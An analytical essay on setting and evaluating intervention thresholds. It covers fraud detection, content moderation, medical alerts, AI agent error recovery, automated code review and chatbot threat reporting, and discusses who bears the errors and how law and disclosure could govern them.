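A platform can also estimate how much harmful content users encountered by sampling posts according to how many people saw each one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this every day. User reports can't replace this sampling, since people rarely report harmful content they went looking for. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports was only weakly related to how much harmful content users encountered.

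Pinterest picks widely seen and risky-looking posts more often to find more violations with the same number of labels, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose it checked one in 100 risky posts and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each risky post in the sample would count as 100 posts, and each of the others as 10,000. The software's scores affect which posts Pinterest checks, but they don't decide whether a post counts as a violation.

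Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. But when harm is rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort the estimate of how common it is. Suppose 1,000 of a million views are of harmful posts. If the model correctly flags 90% of the harmful views and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it flags 900 harmful views and 999 harmless ones, so harm looks almost twice as common as it is.

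Pinterest can correct for this if it knows the model's error rates, but measuring them takes a large sample too. If people check 3,000 harmless posts and find that the model wrongly flagged none of them, its false alarm rate could still be 0.1%.

If the platform records each sampled post's score, it can estimate how many violations and how many harmless posts a lower threshold would have removed.

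### Testing in silence

In silent mode, nobody acts on the new system's forecasts, so the system can't distort the results. The organisation records the forecasts and later compares them with what happened. A hospital can calculate how many alerts each possible threshold would have produced and how many emergencies those alerts would have preceded.

Existing decisions can distort assessments of a system's predictions. If doctors already treat the sickest patients successfully, software that correctly identifies those patients will seem to raise false alarms. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) examines forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. For the other patients, it uses experts' guesses about what would have happened and acknowledges that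 these are imperfect.

A silent test of a rare harm needs as many cases as an audit, but it can cost much less if the hospital already records the outcomes. The hospital might then only need to wait, even for a test of 100,000 patients.

A hospital can reasonably withhold forecasts from staff while nobody knows whether they are any good, but not once the results show that the system reliably detects a grave danger that staff are missing and could prevent. The hospital should therefore decide before the test what evidence would lead it to end the test.

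### Letting some suspicious cases through

Silent mode can't show what would have happened to cases that an existing system blocks. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes this problem at the payments company Stripe. Stripe trained a model to block likely frauds, then retrained it a year later on newer payments. The new version performed much worse in tests because the first model had blocked the payments that the new one needed to learn from. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat says that this didn't explain such a large drop.

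The solution is to release a few of the suspicious payments at random. In Manapat's invented example, the company lets through 5% of the payments that score above 50, all of which it would normally block.

| Score | Payments | Payments with known outcomes | Frauds among those | Estimated total frauds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

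Each released payment represents 20 flagged payments, so the 4,000 frauds among those released imply 80,000 among all those flagged. The model therefore catches about 89% of all fraud, and 80% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. Without the releases, the company would see a fraud rate of 1.1%, although the true rate is about 9%.

The releases also let 4,000 frauds through. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and almost none with the highest scores, which leads to much smaller losses. With the earlier losses of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, the threshold is a 10% chance of fraud. Compared with blocking, releasing a payment with a 12% chance of fraud increases the average loss by 0.2, and releasing one with a 50% chance increases it by 4.

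Samples near the threshold can also be fairly small unless the threshold is very low. About 400 releases are enough to estimate a 10% fraud rate to within three percentage points. Estimates for payments with very high scores will be rougher. If the company releases one in 1,000 of these payments, each one counts as 1,000 payments in the estimate, so a single unusual case can change the result.

Tax, de Vries and colleagues, who worked at Booking.com, report in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) that online businesses commonly approve a fixed share of transactions to learn how they turn out. Wei shows in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) that, in a simple version of the problem, the best threshold becomes stricter as the decision-maker observes more outcomes. Early leniency is worthwhile because the decision-maker can use what it learns in later cases.

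Insurers face the problem in reverse, because they learn whether a claim was fraudulent by investigating it. If they investigate only the most suspicious claims, they may learn the wrong signs of fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims at random but giving more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection, so that insurers also check some apparently innocent claims.

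Letting suspicious cases proceed is acceptable only if someone can repair the damage. A payment company can set a monthly budget for fraud it allows on purpose and compensate the victims. It should also reimburse the shops, which usually bear the loss in ordinary card fraud. But police can't ethically withdraw protection from a woman at high risk to find out whether her former partner attacks her.

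### Learning from lenient and strict judges

When it would be wrong to release people at random, differences between decision-makers can sometimes provide similar evidence. In New York City, bail cases go largely to whichever judge is working, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know which of the 90 missed their court dates. They can use software to remove the ten it rates riskiest, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the software's 80 missed their court dates, the software chose better than the strict judge. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method *contraction*.

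In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared bail decisions by different judges, using data on 758,027 defendants. Stricter judges jailed 13 more defendants in every 100 than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 6.3 more in every 100, starting with those whom software predicted to be the highest risk.

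Banks and platforms could make the same comparison if they assign cases to reviewers at random. But the comparison provides no information about people whom even the most lenient judge would jail. It also needs many cases for each decision-maker, especially when the harm is rare.

### Trials, and robots that researchers can rewind

A full randomised trial, like the one of kidney alerts, is the most reliable way to measure how much harm an intervention prevents and how much it causes.

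A trial needs even larger samples than an audit. If a harm affects 1 in 1,000 people and an intervention halves that rate, a trial needs about 47,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the intervention prevents only 15% of the harm, the trial needs about 640,000 in each group. A trial is unethical if there is already good evidence that one group will do worse. Someone independent should be able to stop any trial early.

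Researchers can return a simulated robot to an earlier state and run it again. *RESCUE* (October 2026) saved a robot's exact state at many points during its attempts at a task. It then restarted from those points more than 128,000 times, sometimes letting the robot continue and sometimes making it carry out a scripted recovery. It used the original runs to calculate what would have happened if the robot had stopped and begun the task over.

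The monitors passed 61 of 75 assessments of how well and how early they detected failures. But in 15 comparisons with never intervening, no monitor was shown to lower costs.

One monitor's figures show how this can happen. In one test condition, 13.7% of attempts failed, and the monitor caught 88% of the failures, but on average only after 133 of the 220 steps allowed. Stopping a failing attempt that late saved time equivalent to about 0.09 resets, while stopping one that would have succeeded lost about 1.24. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 121 failures, saving the equivalent of 11 resets, but it would also raise about 63 false alarms, losing the equivalent of 78.

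The monitor raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful attempts, but to break even it had to keep that rate to about 1%. Even a detector that caught every failure at the very start would break even at a false alarm rate of only about 3%.

The detection scores were also misleading because every failure in the study was a robot running out of time. A score based on the length of each attempt alone could therefore separate failures from successes perfectly, but only after it was too late to help.

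The costs were assumed, and a failed attempt in the simulation wasted time but broke nothing. Intervening was more promising when failures were common. When the robots were deliberately weakened, one monitor lowered costs in three of six tests, and the largest saving came in the test where 34% of attempts failed.

### Errors that correct themselves

Waiting can be right if the problem is likely to go away without help. In *When to Intervene?* (October 2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues measured how often this happens with AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for users. They found 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings, such as typing a city into the wrong box. The agents corrected 725 of these errors without help.

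| | Desktop tasks | Web tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected unaided | 54.8% | 32.8% |
| Median steps to recover | 2 | 3 |
| Longest recovery | 78 steps | 48 steps |

A supervisor who stepped in at every error would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix it. Waiting two or three steps would avoid many of these interruptions, but some errors would continue for much longer. The best length of wait also depends on the model. On tasks where all three desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 44%, so a rule based on one model may be too cautious for its successor.

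Agents that corrected every error completed 60% of their tasks, compared with 21% for those that corrected none and 18% for those that corrected only some. Errors may be easier to correct in easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that correcting them caused the success.

Duan and colleagues also built software to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would recover. Depending on the agent, it identified between 59% and 75% of the errors that would persist. When it predicted that an error would persist, it was wrong about 30% of the time.

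The researchers never intervened, so the study can't show whether help would have worked better than waiting. They also counted an error as corrected once it no longer obstructed the task. That is a reasonable standard for a search form, but not for an email already sent to the wrong person.

### Meta's looser threshold for code review

Meta has tested approving some changes to its code without human review, because AI tools now help its engineers write more code than reviewers can keep up with. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. One part ranks changes by their risk of causing a serious failure. Others check which parts of the code a change affects and use a language model to read the change.

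Meta first allowed only the safest 25% of changes to pass the risk ranking, then loosened the threshold to the safest 50%. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and over 331,000 of them have gone into Meta's code. Engineers later reversed RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused serious incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues conclude that loosening the threshold did not make the system less safe.

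The comparison can't establish that. RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer incidents than the rest even if its review adds nothing. The published rates also combine RADAR's changes from before and after the threshold moved.

An average like this can hide a problem among the newly approved changes. Suppose 200,000 changes from the safest quarter cause two incidents, and 100,000 newly approved changes from the next-safest quarter cause eight. The overall rate is still only one in 30,000, although the new group is eight times as risky as the old one.

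Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random or test the effect of the new threshold statistically, and that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time. Experts who examined the incidents judged that human reviewers would not have caught any of them. This evidence is more relevant because it addresses what the missing reviews would have achieved, but it relies on judgement after the event.

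Meta could answer the question directly by sending a random half of the newly eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the incidents in each half. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day, so even a test of rare incidents might take only weeks. Reviewing half the changes would use some of the time Meta wanted to save, but only until the test ended.

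## Who sets the threshold, and who answers for it?

Meta decides which code changes skip human review, and it suffers much of the harm when one of them fails. But in most protective systems, when the people who set the threshold make a mistake, much of the harm falls on others.

| System | Who sets the threshold | Who suffers from false alarms | Who suffers from misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts | The software supplier, then a hospital committee | Doctors and pharmacists | Patients |
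| Payments | The bank's risk department | Customers and shops | The bank, the shop or the customer, depending on the refund rules |
| Social networks | Executives | People who write posts | People whom the posts harm |
| Threats made to chatbots | The AI company | Users whom it reports | Victims of an attack |

People harmed when a system doesn't intervene seldom learn that it predicted the harm, so they are less able to complain than a customer who can see that a payment has failed. The public found out about OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge shooter only after the killings.

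### Defaults and committees in hospitals

Hospitals usually base their drug alerts on a commercial database that grades interactions by severity. Doctors, not the supplier, lose time dismissing pointless alerts, but a patient might sue over a missing one. Kesselheim, Cresswell and colleagues (2011) argued in *Clinical Decision Support Systems Could Be Modified To Reduce 'Alert Fatigue'* that fear of lawsuits makes suppliers and hospitals reluctant to remove alerts.

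The hospital can then switch alerts off, usually through a committee. *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025), a checklist from the American Medical Informatics Association, recommends that a working group of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other staff track override rates and decide which alerts to delete, edit or add. The checklist does not list patients among the group's members. It recommends giving staff a way to report unnecessary alerts, but not a way to report harm that an alert might have prevented. A committee that hears mostly about unnecessary alerts will tend to raise its thresholds, even if its members are careful.

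Sometimes a system's developers choose the threshold themselves. Li, Iscoe and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time*, describe software that looks for emergency patients with an opioid addiction so that staff can consider them for a trial of a treatment programme. The developers chose a threshold that would limit alerts. In 2025 the software flagged 28,284 of 866,569 visits, or about 77 a day, and doctors who checked a sample agreed with 89% of the flags.

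The doctors also checked 114 visits that the software had not flagged, and found an addiction in five. Scaling this result up to all visits gives an estimate that the software missed about 60% of cases, with a plausible range of 36% to 76%. In tests on past records, a threshold of 50% caught 55% of the recorded cases with 95% precision, while a threshold of 25% caught 89% with 85% precision. A false alarm takes up a few moments of a clinician's time. A miss could mean that nobody offers the patient buprenorphine, a drug that reduces deaths from opioids, although patients can still get it through ordinary care. Clinicians notice the extra alerts from a lower threshold, but a patient the software does not flag has no reason to suspect that it scored her.

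### Banks and the right to an explanation

Banks rarely tell customers their thresholds, because thieves could use the information. EU data-protection law still gives people some right to contest decisions a computer makes alone, if the effects are serious enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German agency's credit score can itself count as such a decision when lenders rely heavily on it.

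In February 2025 the same court considered a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

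These rights mainly help people a system has acted against. Someone who loses money because a bank's software approved a fraudster's payment can demand a refund where the law provides for one, but she may struggle to argue that the bank made an automated decision *about her*.

### What European and British law require of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported as illegal, as well as when it takes down a post they wrote. Large platforms are not allowed to decide these appeals by software alone.

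The EU's Digital Services Act leaves platforms to set their own thresholds for removing posts. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the severity and probability of the risks they create, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. It also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users post. Platforms must publish indicators of their moderation software's accuracy and possible error rate, but they don't have to reveal the score at which they remove a post.

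Britain's Online Safety Act sets its standard in words, not as a percentage. A platform must treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that all the elements of an offence are present and no such grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. A platform that removes suspected threats only when they score at least 90% may therefore leave up posts that it has reasonable grounds to consider illegal. That depends on whether a score of, say, 70% counts as reasonable grounds and on what else the platform knows.

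Ofcom comes closest to addressing thresholds in its rules on *hash matching*, in which software compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Its code tells platforms to strike an appropriate balance between precision and the share of illegal images they catch. Platforms should consider how serious the risk is on their service, how many matches are false and how well they can correct the errors. Ofcom therefore names the quantities in the formula but leaves each platform to weigh them.

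In June 2025 Ofcom proposed wider use of proactive detection, which looks for harmful content, including grooming, fraud and encouragement of suicide, before anyone reports it. Under the proposal, each platform would judge whether the available software was accurate, effective and unbiased enough for its own service. This flexibility makes sense because a small gardening forum and a large video site face different risks. But a platform that wants to avoid the expense could set its accuracy standard so high that no software passes.

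### What American rules require of medical software

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, reviews some alert thresholds but not others. In 2016 Congress exempted software that makes recommendations to health professionals if they can check the reasoning themselves and the software meets certain other conditions. The FDA's guidance lists ordinary drug-interaction alerts as exempt, so hospitals can switch them on and off without FDA approval.

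In its 2022 guidance, the FDA took a stricter view of software for time-critical decisions, because a doctor may not have time to check the reasoning behind a sepsis warning. In 2024 it authorised a sepsis tool that sorts patients into four risk bands, so the regulator had examined where the manufacturer set the boundaries between them. A January 2026 revision relaxed the guidance for some other software, such as tools that make a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate.

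From 2025, a separate federal rule required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users 31 kinds of information about any predictive tool they supplied, such as its intended use, the data behind it and how well it had performed in tests. In December 2025 the office responsible proposed scrapping these requirements, partly to reduce the burden on suppliers. The rule was meant to inform hospitals and their staff, not patients. It also did not cover the alert threshold each hospital chose, although the sepsis tests at Michigan and Emory showed that the same threshold can catch very different shares of cases at different hospitals.

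### Must an AI company report a threat?

OpenAI chose its own standard for reporting users to the police. Before anyone applies that standard, software with its own thresholds selects which conversations people review. O'Leary promised in her letter to reassess the software's thresholds periodically. If those thresholds are too high, changing the reporting standard achieves little, because reviewers never see the relevant conversations.

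The Digital Services Act requires *hosting services*, which store material for their users, to tell the authorities promptly about any information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is only "likely to take place". That is a lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI applied in June 2025. But how far a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting is unsettled.

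American federal law allows companies to disclose users' messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but generally doesn't require them to. Companies must report child abuse images they find, but they don't have to search for them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law concerns dangerous failures of the models themselves, such as a loss of control, and was not designed for threats by users. More rules may follow. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots introduced this year. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that a coalition of state and local prosecutors has asked the companies to do more without waiting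 for a law.

Canada's proposed law, Bill C-34, would take a middle course by requiring a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when companies *should* notify the national police. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill would not require companies to search for harmful content, apart from possible rules on preventing uploads of child abuse material.

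British Columbia's attorney general wanted the online safety bill to go further but said it could not come soon enough (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). Civil-liberties lawyers worry about regulation going too far. Jenin Younes told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build surveillance systems was "probably a bridge too far", although she found the risk of mass killings hard to dismiss (carried by Dominican Republic Post as *The chatbot murder guide*, 2026).

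The same article describes what may have been a false alarm. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a user to the San Francisco police over alleged threats to its chief executive. The user had claimed to own a rifle, but later told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him. A company has an unusually strong reason to report threats against its own staff, because it would suffer if it failed to report a real one.

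### Why failing to act is treated differently

Courts in Britain, Canada and the United States generally hold people responsible for harm they cause but not for harm they fail to prevent. A stranger who watches a child drown usually had no legal duty to help, however easy the rescue would have been, but a lifeguard does have that duty because she has taken on the job.

The law can favour holding back. In 2023 Britain's Supreme Court ruled on the case of Fiona Philipp, whom fraudsters had tricked into sending £700,000 abroad. It said her bank's basic duty was to carry out her clear instructions promptly, so the bank did not have to question whether they were wise. The court left open whether the bank should have tried harder to get the money back. Parliament has since made banks refund many victims of this kind of fraud, but not when the money goes abroad, as hers did.

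American courts have also been reluctant to punish platforms for inaction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul argued that social networks had aided the group by failing to remove its content. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the companies had mostly stood by rather than actively helped with the attack.

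The main exception relevant to chatbots comes from California. A psychologist there became convinced that a patient was dangerous and asked the campus police to detain him. The police questioned and released the man, who later killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody had warned her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's highest court ruled that therapists who recognise, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against a victim the therapist could reasonably identify.

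British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on this case. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, sets out its eight claims, which include:

- OpenAI failed to warn the police after its reviewers had identified a credible risk.
- It allowed someone it had banned for violent misuse to use ChatGPT again.
- It publicly undertook to detect and report threats, and then did so carelessly.

The province wants OpenAI to cover public costs such as policing, health care and a replacement for the school. Sharma points out that no court has applied the *Tarasoff* duty to an AI company and that every allegation is still untested. A therapist treats one patient at a time and knows each one well, whereas OpenAI knows most of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users only through their messages. But a court might give more weight to what OpenAI's staff knew about this user than to what the company knows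 about users in general.

Extending the duty could increase harm. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states that adopted a mandatory duty to warn with states that did not, and estimated that the duty increased homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, so one such study isn't conclusive, but the result supports Diab's fear that people will tell chatbots less if companies report their users.

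### When a forecast counts as knowledge

Forecasts matter in court because a company may defend itself by saying it could not have foreseen the harm. In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company answered that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's leaders allegedly rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

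A company may choose not to predict harms if predicting them makes it liable. Suppose that 100 frauds pass through a company each year, and that courts make it pay only for frauds its software had flagged. Without any software, it pays for none of them. If it buys software that flags 60 and it stops 45 of those, it has to pay for the other 15, so it is worse off even though its customers are safer.

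Under two American court rulings in the 1990s, an online service that moderated users' posts risked more liability than one that did not. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, which did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court ruled that its rival Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services in most cases whether they remove users' posts or leave them up. It is disputed whether the same law protects what a chatbot writes itself.

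Under EU law, a hosting service can become liable if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly. To avoid discouraging services from searching for such content, the Digital Services Act says they don't lose their protection from liability merely because they searched voluntarily, in good faith and with care. These rules leave open whether a score counts as knowledge. A platform that gives a post a 60% chance of being illegal knows only that it may well be, and nobody could review every such post immediately.

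A court can also ask what a careful company *should* have known, so that companies no longer benefit from ignorance. But if being careful means scanning every private conversation, this test leads to the surveillance that Younes objects to. A narrower test would judge companies on how they handled the warnings they had: whether a person reviewed the case, how quickly, and whether the decision followed a sensible written standard. Companies would still have little reason to start looking for warnings, so lawmakers might also need to require them to look for a few especially grave harms.

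### What do the public think?

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans to act as moderators. They showed respondents invented cases of false posts and randomly varied details such as the topic, the author's political side and number of followers, how much harm the post would do, and whether the author had posted misinformation before. For each case, respondents decided whether to remove the post and whether to penalise the account.

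Respondents chose to remove 71% of posts denying the Holocaust, 69% of those denying an election result, 66% of those opposing vaccination and 58% of those denying climate change. They were more willing to act when the consequences were severe or the author was a repeat offender, and less willing to suspend an account than to remove a post. These choices fit the formula fairly well, since severe harm justifies a lower threshold and a mistaken suspension does more damage than a mistaken removal. But the author's number of followers made little difference, even though reach is one of the main things platforms consider.

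The study can't show where people would set a threshold, because respondents knew that each post was false and how much harm it had done, while a platform has only forecasts of both. Republicans were also less willing to remove posts than Democrats were, so a threshold based on the majority's preference would leave many users unhappy.

People may also judge software more harshly than humans for doing nothing. In *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran 13 experiments with 7,670 participants. In the basic story, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and either a repairman or a repair robot can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Participants read what the repairman or robot did and said how much blame he or it deserved.

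People had broadly similar views about what a human and a robot *should* do. But when the decision-maker did not divert the train and the four miners died, people blamed the robot more than the human. Blame did not differ consistently when the decision-maker diverted the train and killed the one miner. Malle and colleagues suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice but not with a machine, though their evidence for this was mixed.

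The dilemma is very different from an ordinary decision about a £5 payment, because it involves certain deaths rather than a forecast that could be wrong. But if the finding applies to protective software, an organisation could be blamed more for its system's misses than a human reviewer would be for the same choices. That would give the organisation a reason to set the threshold lower than the harms justify, or to put a human in charge of the decision mainly to absorb the blame.

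### Experts, regulators or the people affected?

Some people would leave thresholds to experts who study the results. The Dutch intensive care panel is a good example because its members knew which drug combinations their colleagues could manage safely. Experts can establish how many emergencies a threshold misses and how many needless alerts it causes. But they have no special authority to say how many needless alerts are acceptable to avoid one missed emergency, and they may give extra weight to the burdens on their own profession.

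Others want regulators to set minimum standards. The EU's limits on card fraud show that a law can set a numerical standard, but fraud is unusually easy to count. Vague standards with heavy penalties can lead companies to intervene too much. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* makes this argument about the Canadian bill, which would allow penalties of up to 3% of a company's global revenue. MediaPolicy.ca describes a similar worry that, although the bill would not require platforms to remove hate speech, the fines might encourage them to interpret the term broadly.

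In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), Takáts used an economic model to show that large fines for failing to report money laundering can make banks report almost everything. The authorities then receive so many reports that they can't pick out the important ones. The same could happen to police who receive reports from chatbot companies.

The Canadian bill could at least protect against this by stating what companies must weigh. For social media, it would forbid the regulator to demand measures against harmful content if they unreasonably limit expression, but the equivalent section on chatbots has no such rule. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026), a law professor who supports the bill's general aim, counts 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to others, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a commission that does not yet exist. He wants Parliament to put the safety standards in the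 act itself. That would make them easier to debate in public but harder to correct.

A third proposal is to let the people affected choose. This works best when the consequences fall mainly on the person choosing, as with filters that let users hide rude posts, and badly when protecting one person restricts another. The target of a threat and a person whose joke looks like a threat are both affected, but they would choose different thresholds. A panel of citizens could hear from both sides, but its members would need to understand the error rates, and a company would still have to apply their standard thousands of times a day.

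### Should companies publish their thresholds?

Publishing the threshold would at least let outsiders argue about it. Nobody outside Meta could object to its 95% threshold for banning advertisers until Reuters revealed it using leaked documents.

The usual objection to publishing a threshold is that wrongdoers will stay just below it. This is a serious problem if they can tell how close they are, as criminals can when they split cash deposits to avoid the American reporting limit of $10,000. It is less serious if the threshold applies to a hidden score, since a fraudster who knows that a company bans people at 95% still doesn't know whether his own score is 60% or 94%. He can experiment with many accounts, but he can do that whether or not the company publishes the threshold. Publishing the signs that raise a score would help him much more than publishing the threshold.

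Error rates are safer to publish than detection rules, and more informative. For example, a bank could report that 40% of the payments it blocked last year were honest, and that a random check found fraud in three of every 10,000 payments it let through. Customers could use these figures to compare banks, and they would be of little use to a thief. But a platform can raise the share of its removals that are correct just by removing less, so it also has to publish an estimate of what it misses.

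Canada's bill shows how easily a disclosure law can omit important information. It would make social networks report how much harmful content was accessible on their services, but it doesn't explicitly require them to count wrongful removals. Chatbot companies would have to report how many times they notified the police and any criteria they used, but not how many worrying cases they reviewed and decided not to refer. Anyone judging a decision like OpenAI's would need that number.

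The public version of these reports could also omit trade secrets and confidential technical information, and a company might claim that its threshold is both. The regulator would still see more than the public does, and could give approved researchers access to some of the underlying data. The regulator and researchers could then identify a badly chosen threshold without helping anyone evade it. These checks would depend on whether the regulator is willing to use its powers and whether companies keep records of the cases in which they chose not to intervene.
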